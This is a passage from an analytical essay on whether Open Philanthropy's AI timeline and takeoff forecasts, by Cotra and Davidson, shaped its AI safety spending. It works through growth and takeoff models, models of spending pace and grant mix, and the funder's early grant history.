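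This answers the objection about ideas well, because it uses one of the most pessimistic estimates available and still passes easily. But it assumes that AI replaces nearly all labour, and the objection about bottlenecks is that AI won't.

### Bottlenecks

Davidson illustrates the problem with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still assembles the sandwich, sandwiches come out no faster than that person can work. Farming shows the same effect across a whole economy. It was once a very large part of output, but it shrank to a small part after machines made it vastly more productive, so further improvements there now barely affect overall growth. The economists Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones built this into a 2017 growth model, in which one essential task that machines cannot do eventually holds back everything else.

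Davidson accepted the logic and made several replies:

- If AI can do every task, no bottleneck is left. This is why a century of partial automation, which did not speed growth up, tells us little about full automation.
- Firms can sometimes redesign their work so that the troublesome task is no longer needed.
- A bottleneck can take a long time to bind. If people always insist on human carers, care might end up as most of the economy, but output of everything else could grow explosively for years before that.

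Other obstacles do not depend on which tasks AI can do. Governments may restrict AI, mines and factories take time to build, and some experiments cannot be hurried. Davidson answered that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge, and that one country removing them would be enough. He also pointed out that large economies have grown by 10% a year and that people already run businesses growing by 30%. The comparison with economies is weak, as he partly conceded, because those countries were adopting technology invented elsewhere, whereas an economy growing by 30% at the frontier would also have to invent it.

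He estimated only about a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth in a world with AI that could replace workers. He also wrote that he had "spent very little time thinking about this issue", and Cotra had said something similar about algorithmic progress.

Evidence from the economy at the time was mostly against Davidson. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven signs that computing was pushing the United States towards explosive growth, such as a rising share of income going to capital. Five were absent, and the other two suggested explosive growth would come in about 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. In the best survey he could find, every economist was at least 90% sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He discounted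 this partly because the economists had been shown only twentieth-century growth rates and had not been asked about explosive growth.

His argument from history is also fragile. It relies on growth having risen tenfold before, but the size of that rise depends on poor data about the distant past. If growth was near zero for most of history, it has risen far more than tenfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth look plausible. The largest increase on record is about three percentage points. Still, the argument does show that "it has never happened" is a bad reason to rule out 30% growth, since people in 1750 could have said the same about 3%.

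### The growth report's probability

The report gives two figures. The conclusion says "more than 10%" for explosive growth this century, which is a lower limit: more than a 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI in time, multiplied by more than a one-in-three chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. An appendix gives Davidson's own estimate of about 30%, which he reached in these steps:

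- a 45% chance that by 2080 AI can do any job a person could do remotely
- an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth
- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it.

These probabilities multiply to 27%, and Davidson added a little for explosive growth from some other cause. If the chance of a bottleneck were 75% instead of 25%, the product would be 9%. Davidson said that on another day he might have given anything from 15% to 60%. He thought growth was more likely to slow than to explode, and put the chance of a slowdown at about 40%, because population growth is falling and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as a result.

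Davidson based the 45% largely on earlier reports, giving 70% of the weight to Cotra's framework and splitting the rest between a survey of AI researchers and his own priors report. Readers who already knew Cotra's forecast therefore learned almost nothing new from the growth report about when AI would arrive, but it gave them a persuasive reason not to reject her forecast on economic grounds.

### Measuring a takeoff

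The growth report contains little about how quickly the change would come. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of the 2023 work, Davidson lists several reasons why a funder of safety research should care about speed. A fast takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point at which nobody can do anything about it. It also gives researchers less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and makes one company or country more likely to get decisively ahead.

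Davidson's two milestones for takeoff are AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. A plumber's work counts in part, because diagnosing a faulty boiler is cognitive but turning a spanner is not. "Readily" means that employers would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. Automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He rejected 5% because driverless vehicles alone might account for it, and 50% because the world might already be transforming by then.

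The milestones describe what AI could do, and employers might take years to put it to use. Davidson admitted that nobody can measure the milestones directly, so the forecast is hard to check even as AI develops.

### The gap and the speed of crossing it

The takeoff report keeps Cotra's assumption that enough computation would produce the required system. It combines her three trends in one quantity:

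effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × quality of software

If better algorithms make training ten times more efficient between 2020 and 2025, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. Takeoff time is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, with 10³² FLOP for the 20% system and 10³⁶ for the full one, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

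The evidence for the 10,000 is thin, as he said himself:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about 100,000.
- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. He extrapolated "heroically" to a brain ten times larger and some 120 extra points. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training, which makes the gap about 100.
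- If AI could do 20% of tasks after training on short tasks but needed feedback over months to do the rest, the gap would be more than 100,000.

The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, so they might automate a fifth of the economy long before they could do the rest, which would widen the gap.

Davidson first estimated the speed without counting any help from AI itself. After "wake-up", his term for when investors grasp what AI is worth, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year. Growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year when developers can no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to one run. The average is about threefold a year, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years.

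### What happens when AI does some of the research

Partial automation speeds this up. If AI does half of all research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other half, with twice as many people on each task, so research output at least doubles. Developers can also run far more AI workers than there were human ones, which raises output further until the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck. On Davidson's best guess about that bottleneck, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The multiplier is 1.25 to about 2 for 20% automation, 2 to 8 for 50%, and 4 to 64 for 75%.

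More research leads to better algorithms and cheaper chips. These increase effective compute, which lets AI automate more research. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, add a second feedback loop, in which AI that does more of the economy's work attracts more investment, which pays for better AI.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the last 80% of tasks would take 12 years to automate at a steady pace, the time Davidson's full model gives without help from AI. If research speed is instead proportional to 1/(1 − x), the lower of the two limits, going from 20% to 60% takes 3.6 years instead of six, and going from 60% to 100% takes 1.2 years instead of six. The total is 4.8 years, close to the five that the full model gives when AI helps with the research.

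The last step was to replace the best guesses with ranges and run the model 10,000 times. Davidson's successive estimates, from the summary that Open Philanthropy published, are these:

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating research | 5 |
| Full model with uncertain inputs, median of 10,000 runs | 3 |

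The median is shorter than the best guess for two reasons. Davidson excluded combinations of inputs under which AI would already have automated more than 1% of the economy, which cut the typical gap from 10,000 times to about 2,000 times. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already have taken over much of its own development by the time it could do 20% of the wider economy's tasks.

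A tenth of the runs took less than ten months and a tenth took more than 12 years. Davidson then used his judgment to adjust the results for things the model left out. He kept the median of three years but gave a 10% chance to less than four months and a 10% chance to more than 20 years. Most doctorates take longer than three years, so a funder who began training researchers at the 20% mark would mostly be too late.

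Davidson expected the next stage, from AI that matches professionals at every cognitive task to AI far beyond them, to take less than a year. Scott Alexander's 2023 review on Astral Codex Ten, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, quotes a calculation that is part of Davidson's reasoning. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. If doubling became 100 times harder, it would take four million. But the chips that trained the first such system could run about 100 million copies of it using a tenth of their capacity, and those copies could do four million years of work in a few weeks. The calculation depends on the assumption that 100 million workers can share a job without getting in one another's way.

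### The inputs that matter most

Davidson ranks the amount of computation needed to train AI that can do everything, which he took from Cotra, as the most important input. When he lowered its median from about 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³¹, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034. A lower requirement shortens takeoff because the gap developers cross during takeoff can't be larger than the total distance left to AI that can do everything. Developers would also start crossing that gap while a single training run used only a small part of the world's chips, so they could speed up just by using more of them.

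The size of the gap comes next, and then the "parallelisation penalty", which describes how much faster research goes when more people work on it. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times faster at a value of 0.7, but only 1.07 times faster at 0.1, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for results. Trent Kannegieter, who wrote a long review arguing for later dates, found that lowering the value from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by five years if Davidson's other best guesses stay the same.

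Alexander tried different inputs on the interactive website that Epoch AI built for the model. He could easily change the date of full automation, but found it harder to remove the sudden acceleration near the end. It disappeared when he set either the parallelisation penalty or the measure of how well AI can substitute for human researchers to values that he thought did not match real economies. It also disappeared when he chose the website's "conservative" settings and returned those two inputs to normal, though he could not tell which of the other inputs was responsible. The broad claim that automated research would sharply speed up AI progress is therefore less sensitive to the inputs than the three-year figure, but it does not hold under every setting that Davidson considered reasonable.

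### Ten years off the biological anchors

The takeoff model gives a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson compared this with 2053 for Cotra's framework, although he used essentially her distribution for the computation required. His endpoint is also harder to reach than hers, so the real difference is larger than ten years. In his main scenario, help from early AI systems accounted for about six years of the difference. Assumptions about spending accounted for another two. Cotra assumed that spending would nearly stop growing once a training run cost about $200 billion, while Davidson let it keep doubling about every three years.

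Surprisingly, if the computation needed for full automation stays the same, full automation arrives earlier when takeoff is slower. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes useful long before it can do everything, so it has more years to speed up research. A funder could therefore face early full automation with a long warning, or later full automation with almost none.

Alexander wrote that Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 partly because the takeoff work convinced her. She published that estimate in August 2022, five months before Davidson shared his draft, so she must have relied on an earlier version, which is plausible since he thanks her for her feedback. Because she drew on his work, outsiders cannot treat the two dates as independent estimates that happen to agree. Alexander also suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer matches the fashionable one, which in 2023 was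 the 2030s or early 2040s. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff estimate, because there was no fashionable answer for it to match.

### What the takeoff model leaves out

Yudkowsky's objection to the biological anchors, that a new method could make such projections irrelevant, applies to this model too. Alexander notes in his review that Davidson mostly assumed this wouldn't happen. But Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a large jump around the human level, and raised his estimate of the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year because of it.

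Other omissions point towards a slower takeoff. The model has no delay between building a system and using it, and it moves workers instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Davidson lengthened his overall estimate by about 30% to allow for such delays. He also acknowledged that AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, which is a precedent for slower progress. But he suggested that those games had attracted less investment and that AI had not helped to improve its own play.

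The assumption about the timing of "wake-up" became outdated fastest. Davidson finished his draft within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and in his main scenario investors did not wake up until about 2034. By June 2023 Alexander thought this "way too conservative". Davidson also used too low a rate of software progress, which he had taken from Cotra. Most measurements he knew of showed quality doubling every one to two years, not every two and a half, and he warned that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years.

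The model also leaves out data, which later became a subject of dispute. Training AI systems takes examples and practice environments as well as computation, and Davidson noted in 2023 that a data shortage could slow takeoff. He returned to the question in September 2026, by then at the research organisation Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*.

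## What would we expect to see if the reports had changed spending?

Davidson's median estimate of a three-year takeoff is a reason for a funder to spend quickly, while his 20% chance of AGI by 2100 is a reason to spend more slowly. He released the two figures less than two years apart, so a funder who believed both would have had to weigh one against the other. We need to know in which direction the reports should have changed spending before asking whether they did.

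### What each report implies for a budget

The answer depends on what the funder believed beforehand. For someone who expected no transformative AI this century, all four reports are reasons to spend more on AI safety. But at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more since 2016. The table shows what believing each report would add for a funder who already held that view.

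| Report | Main figures | Total for AI | Timing | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | 15% by 2036, median about 2050 | Slightly more | Some now, much of it over decades | Work on current AI systems, plus slow field-building |
| Semi-informative priors (2021) | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 | Less | Later | Broad work that pays off over a generation |
| Explosive growth (2021) | At least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century | More | No change | Little guidance |
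| Compute-centric takeoff (2023) | Three years from 20% to full automation, median date 2043 | More | Sooner | Specific plans, and people trained in advance |

Biological anchors gives a weaker reason to raise a budget than its reputation suggests. Cotra's 15% estimate is only five percentage points above Karnofsky's minimum, and she puts about half of her probability after 2050, when a patient funder would still have money to spend.

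A funder who believed only the priors report would have a reason to cut spending. But Cotra told Filan that she treated the priors work and the growth work as sanity checks on her own method, and would worry only if they diverged widely from it. The priors report and Cotra's forecast are fairly close on the chance by 2036 (8% and 15%) but far apart on the chance by 2100 (20% and nearly 80%). A funder who cared mostly about the next 15 years could reasonably have concluded that her method passed the check.

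The growth report affects estimates of how much is at stake with AI, but hardly affects estimates of when AI will arrive, since Davidson took most of his dates from Cotra. If AI could multiply the world's growth rate by ten, AI work becomes more valuable relative to malaria nets whether AI arrives in 2035 or 2085.

Takeoff speed matters mainly for the timing of grants. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, thought that AI able to do all cognitive work could very likely permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to, so safety grants have to produce results before such AI exists. He also connected speed with the mix of grants, reasoning in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a slow takeoff gives weaker AI time to reshape geopolitics and cyber conflict first, which might favour building general influence over making specific plans. A fast takeoff would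 then favour specific plans.

Even if takeoff is fast, it is unclear whether a funder should spend early. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that a funder who waits can hire AI systems that fully replace human workers and get more for each dollar. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* replies that grants made now create more things to fund within one to five years, and that people should spend while they still hold some power.

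### How much faster should a believer spend?

A forecast affects individual grants through the funding bar, the minimum value for money a grant must offer. Cotra explained to Filan that an unplanned million dollars this year comes out of the last grant the funder would ever have made. So the funder should set its bar at that last grant's value for money. If AI arrives sooner, the last grant is worth less, because more of the money saved for the 2040s would come too late. A funder that came to expect AI sooner should therefore have lowered its bar and approved grants it used to turn down.

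Researchers outside Open Philanthropy tried to calculate the right pace of spending while the reports were coming out. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) models donors with a fixed fortune who decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and earn a return on the rest. AGI arrives on an uncertain date. If the donors have not funded enough research by then, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend what is left on other good things. If the median arrival date is 2050, the best plan peaks at about 3% of the fortune a year. If the median is ten years away, the donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

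Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who buys research and influence over AI developers, both with diminishing returns. Their best rates for the rest of the 2020s are much higher:

- 25% to 35% a year of the money meant for AI, if the median date for AGI is 2030
- about 8% to 18%, if it is 2040
- about 5% to 15%, if it is 2050.

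The range for each date comes from different assumptions about how hard safety is. They put the actual spending rate at 3% a year at most. They guessed that donors had set aside $4 billion for AI, so that would be at most $120 million a year. Their figure for a 2040 median and medium difficulty was 12%, or $480 million a year.

In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending. The recommended levels differ largely because the models assign different values to leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance that AGI goes well, so money unspent when AGI arrives is wasted, while Dickens's donors still value it. William Kiely objected in a comment that money would hardly matter in a world with friendly AGI. Dickens replied that an earlier version of his model had ignored leftover money and called for much faster spending, and that he changed it to show that the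 link between timelines and pace did not depend on treating leftover money as worthless.

Cook (2022) estimated the value of an accurate forecast in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* by comparing a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. If a funder goes from being almost certain of the later date to almost certain of the earlier one, changing its spending to match improves its discounted chance of success by 40%. The improvement is 20% if the funder's view changes in the opposite direction. But a funder whose confidence in the early date changes by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing by adjusting its spending.

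He also found that donors were spending well below the best rate even for the later date, so a rise in AI spending is poor evidence that anyone believed a forecast. If donors were underspending on every plausible timeline, a sensible funder would have raised its AI budget whichever of the four reports it had read, even if it had read none.

Alex HT, another commenter on Dickens's post, suspected that Open Philanthropy based its pace of spending on how many good projects it could find and paid little attention to timelines. Dickens replied that the best rate of spending still matters to anyone who expects to be able to fund more projects later. If Alex HT was right, a persuasive forecast would have led first to attempts to create projects, such as scholarships and new organisations, and would have affected total spending only a year or more later.

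### A toy model of the mix

A forecast can also change what a funder buys with a fixed budget. Suppose the funder divides its money between work that pays off only if transformative AI comes early and work that pays off only if it comes late. Let p be the probability that AI comes early, and let w be how many times easier it is to influence the outcome in that case. Returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of the money on one side brings the same gain. If a share x of the budget goes to early work, the expected good is

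p × w × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

The best split is the one at which the last dollar does equal good on both sides:

p × w / x = (1 − p) / (1 − x)

Solving for x gives

x = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If "early" means by 2036, the forecasts already described supply values for p. The 20% row is there for comparison.

| Chance of AI by 2036 | Early share, w = 1 | Early share, w = 5 | Early share, w = 20 |
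|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Davidson's priors report) | 8% | 30% | 63% |
| 10% (Karnofsky's minimum) | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 15% (Cotra, 2020) | 15% | 47% | 78% |
| 20% | 20% | 56% | 83% |
| 35% (Cotra, 2022) | 35% | 73% | 92% |

Davidson's figure is for AGI, a slightly harder target than transformative AI, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

The model gives a rough upper limit on how much the early reports could have raised spending. A funder who started at 10% and adopted Cotra's 15% would raise its early spending by half if w is 1, by about a third if w is 5, and by about an eighth if w is 20. Davidson's priors report would lower early spending a little. Cotra's move to 35% in August 2022 is a much bigger change, enough to double early spending if w is 5, but that figure came from a short update to her own opinion and isn't in any of the four reports. So if Open Philanthropy's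 spending on near-term AI work tripled soon after the 2020 report, the forecast in that report could explain only a small part of the increase.

The model takes the total budget as given, so it bears most directly on how the money is divided. But a funder can treat its savings as the money for scenarios where advanced AI arrives late. A larger share for early scenarios then means spending faster, so the same arithmetic applies to the pace of spending.

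### Do timeline estimates hardly matter?

Some people argue that the forecasts don't change spending, because funders act on the early scenarios anyway. Researchers used this argument to defend Open Philanthropy's technical grants in replies to Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. They argued roughly that if AI comes early, few people will have worked on its safety, the danger will probably be greater, and the systems will resemble ones that researchers can already study. If AI comes late, governments and other donors will have had decades to act, and today's funder can still give then. On this view, a grant does more good in the early case, so a funder should plan for that case as long as it is reasonably likely, and it matters little whether its probability is 10% or 20%.

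In the toy model, this is a claim that w is large, and it holds up moderately well. With w at 20, a funder who thinks early AI is only 10% likely already gives early work 69% of the money, and doubling the probability adds 14 points. With w at 5, the same doubling moves a fifth of the budget. The doubling multiplies the ratio of early to late spending by 2.25 whatever w is. When w is large, there is less late money left to move, but even at 20 the late work loses almost half its funding, which its grantees would certainly notice.

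A wrong forecast does less harm than those shifts suggest. If w is 1, a funder that plans for 10% when the right figure is 20% does as badly as one that splits its money correctly but has 4% less of it. The equivalent loss of money is about 8% if w is 5 and 5% if w is 20. Near the best split, moving a dollar from one side to the other gains almost nothing. This matches what Cook found with a much more elaborate model.

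The argument breaks down when the probability of early AI is very low. If the chance is only 1%, a funder with w at 20 should give early work 17% of the money. If it does so and the chance is actually 10%, it wastes the equivalent of nearly half its budget. So someone has to show that the chance is higher than 1%, which is the kind of thing the reports tried to do. Davidson's 5% floor for forecasts based only on past failure partly shows this, though his own range went down to 1%. If one accepts the leverage argument, this is the strongest remaining case that the reports were useful.

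A large enough change in the forecast would matter too. Early in 2021 Kokotajlo wondered whether moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 would change much, because people mostly choose work that is tractable, neglected and suited to them. Cotra replied that it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that colleagues were looking for projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines than hers. The toy model's results support her view. A median of 2032 puts p above 50%, which raises the early share from 47% to at least 83% when w is 5, and from 78% to at least 95% when w is 20.

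Nobody has measured w, and it may be lower for money than for people. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a sudden takeoff makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 case. Funders probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully when there is no time to build organisations or train people.

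That is a good objection to treating w as large today. It is weaker for 2020, when a funder planning for 2036 had 16 years, enough time for several cohorts of students to finish doctorates.

### Four accounts of the money

AI safety spending rose after 2020. There are at least four possible explanations, and we would expect to see different evidence under each.

If the reports had changed spending, we would expect AI's share of Open Philanthropy's giving to have departed from its earlier trend around the time staff absorbed them. A rise in the donors' giving across all causes would not be evidence of an effect. The share would have risen modestly after the biological anchors report, little or not at all after the priors report, and more after the takeoff report. We would also expect the people setting budgets to have used the reports' estimates, and the funding bar to have moved with those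 estimates.

Publication dates are only a loose guide to when spending would have changed, because staff could read drafts. Cotra had done most of her work by July 2020. An engineer on the takeoff model recalled in a reply to Yudkowsky that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, more than a year before he shared the draft. Grants also take months to investigate, so an effect could appear anywhere from a year before a report's release to a year or two after it.

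If the reports changed only the mix of grants, total spending should have stayed on its earlier path. By Cotra's reasoning, more money should have gone to work on particular AI architectures and companies, and less to projects that take a generation to produce results. If the reports changed only the funder's confidence, even the mix might look the same. The evidence would then be in how staff argued, for instance whether they began citing the reports when recruiting people or explaining themselves to sceptics.

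A third possibility is that the reports rationalised a decision Open Philanthropy had already taken. If so, the decision and most of the growth plan should predate September 2020, and the budget should not have responded to unwelcome results. The priors report is the best test available, because its median date for AGI is after 2100. Open Philanthropy raised its AI budget after publishing that report's 80% chance of no AGI this century, so it was evidently not following the report. But this doesn't prove rationalisation, because Open Philanthropy could reasonably have trusted Cotra's method more, or cared only about the years before 2036, when the two forecasts differ much less.

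Rationalisation is also hard to tell from honest confirmation, since both leave the same grant record. They differ in how Open Philanthropy would have responded to the opposite answer, and it never got one strong enough to show how it would respond.

Finally, progress in AI may have driven both the forecasts and the spending. Better systems shortened Cotra's timelines between 2020 and 2022, and they could have alarmed grantmakers directly. If so, spending should have risen after events such as the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, and funders and governments that ignored the reports should have raised their spending at about the same time. If Open Philanthropy raised its spending well before they did, AI progress alone is a poor explanation, though its staff may just have been watching AI more closely.

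The most informative period is late 2020 to autumn 2022, because three of the four reports came out in its first year and ChatGPT had not yet made AI a public concern. A rise in Moskovitz's wealth could still have increased spending on every cause, so AI's share of spending is a better measure than the dollar amount. The takeoff report is much harder to assess. Davidson shared his draft within about two months of ChatGPT's release, so comparing dates cannot separate their effects.

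## Had the funder already decided to prioritise AI before the reports?

Open Philanthropy named AI risk a major priority in April 2016, more than four years before Cotra posted the first of the four reports. Karnofsky had made an informal forecast in 2015, mostly by talking to a few AI researchers he knew, and it influenced that decision. By 2020 the organisation had still not settled how much money to spend on AI risk.

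### From doubt to a first grant

Karnofsky first heard the arguments about AI risk in 2007 but did little about them for years, as he recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He accepted that a very powerful AI system might pursue goals at odds with human ones. But hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was warning about the risk, so he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. In a long critique of MIRI published in 2012, he guessed that the missing counterargument was that people would build AI as a "tool" that answers questions, not as an "agent" that acts by itself.

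Karnofsky changed his mind after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or criticise the book, but it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that the problem was real. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents. In early 2015, a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, finally convinced him that the experts had no hidden counterargument, because no academic field had taken on the question.

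The early reasons for funding AI safety did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment" but ranked biosecurity first. Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to AI safety research, and the staff were unsure what would be left to fund. That August Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, to pay for more of the proposals that Musk's money had attracted (GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015)).

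The same month, they published Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a report on AI as a possible cause. It was a "shallow investigation", a brief look to help decide what to research further, and it gave no probability of its own. It cited a survey in which many AI researchers saw a 10% chance that machines would do most human jobs within ten years, but the staff had not vetted those answers. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and they listed the timing of advanced AI as a question still to investigate. They argued that the danger was plausible, the stakes were enormous and almost nobody was working on it. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

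### Where the 10% came from

During 2015 Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the probability of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

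He started with surveys of experts. In the one he trusted most, leading AI researchers gave a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). He thought the answers were mostly off the cuff. Enthusiasts might name dates that were too early, while researchers who extrapolated from past progress might err the other way because they overlooked the money and people entering the field.

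Karnofsky next looked at computing trends. Affordable computers might already match the processing power of a human brain, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. He thought this had very limited relevance to what AI would be able to do, but he would have been more doubtful if such computers had clearly been several decades away.

Karnofsky gave most weight to long conversations with three friends who worked on AI: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other young researchers listed "core open problems", types of reasoning that people could do but AI systems could not. None clearly required many breakthroughs or decades of trial and error, and several might have overlapping solutions. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning plus one to three more advances of similar importance might be enough for transformative AI. The group's estimates pointed to at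 least a 10% chance of this within 20 years.

He also considered the history of failed predictions about AI. He found that researchers had clearly been too optimistic in one period, before the mid-1970s, and thought they had been fairly careful since. To show that he did not assign a 10% chance to every exciting technology, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

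Karnofsky admitted that his main evidence was the judgement of a few friends who were early in their careers and did not represent their field. He also wrote that he had relied on so many undocumented conversations that he did not expect the post to convince outsiders. To find critics, he and his colleagues asked 35 other researchers to talk and held 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although some of the most likely sceptics declined to talk. This is reasonable evidence that the 10% figure was not absurd, but poor evidence that it was closer to the truth than 3% or 30%.

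### What the 10% changed

Karnofsky wrote that without this view AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it as highly. He gave his reasons in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. Philanthropy often works by slowly building up organisations and fields of research, so a deadline 20 years away is "urgent" to a philanthropist.

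The forecast also weakened his main reservation, that nothing useful could be done yet. He had long suspected that AI in the distant future would be too different from today's for current safety research to apply. This worried him less if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also come to think that plenty of technical work was worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

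Karnofsky argued that the stakes more than made up for the 90% chance that nothing transformative would happen within 20 years. A problem with a 10% chance of arising has to be ten times as important as one that is certain to arise to deserve the same attention. At 1% it has to be 100 times as important, and at Cotra's 15% about seven times. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% could therefore move AI ahead of several other causes, while raising it from 10% to 15% would change AI's rank only if it had been nearly level with another cause. Karnofsky had put AI's importance in a different class from that of any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had considered.

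At first, prioritising AI meant committing staff time more than money. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky assigned Daniel Dewey to AI full-time and said that he and Nick Beckstead, another senior generalist, would also put significant time into it. He expected this to slow the search for other causes, and accepted that. He did not promise many grants, because few projects were ready to fund.

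### The early grants

Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2016 came to about $11 million, out of more than $100 million for all causes. AI received less than biosecurity, criminal justice reform or farm animal welfare. According to Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, the largest AI grants were these:

- $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley
- $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms
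- about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford
- $500,000 to MIRI.

He described AI as a "very long-time-horizon cause". Funding university centres fits that description, since a centre may take years to train its first researchers.

The next big grant came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The staff expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the research the money would pay for. They explained the size of the grant partly by when transformative AI might arrive. If it arrived within 20 years, in their view, the cause would be "disproportionately important" and OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. They also thought it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and hoped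 that a close relationship with a leading laboratory would help them respond to whatever happened.

Three years before the first report, Open Philanthropy justified its grant to OpenAI by arguing that a grant does more good if AI comes early. Researchers who made the same argument in 2025 to defend the funder's record were therefore not inventing it in hindsight. The case for the OpenAI grant only required early AI to be reasonably likely, so a more exact probability would probably have made little difference.

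Open Philanthropy also disclosed on the grant page that Amodei and Christiano, both technical advisers to the funder, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. As an adviser, Amodei had helped form the 10% estimate, and he now worked for the organisation that received the largest grant justified by it. This was a good reason to have someone else check the estimate, though it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

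In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises governments on technology policy. By the end of that year, Open Philanthropy had made 20 grants intended at least partly to improve AI governance, according to its post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The post appeared within a few months of Cotra's draft, yet it refers readers to Karnofsky's 2016 post on the philanthropic opportunity for an explanation of why Open Philanthropy focuses on transformative AI. It credits Cotra with the wording of its definition. According to the post, annual spending on governance depended on staff time and especially on which opportunities turned up.

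### How biological anchors grew out of the 2016 view

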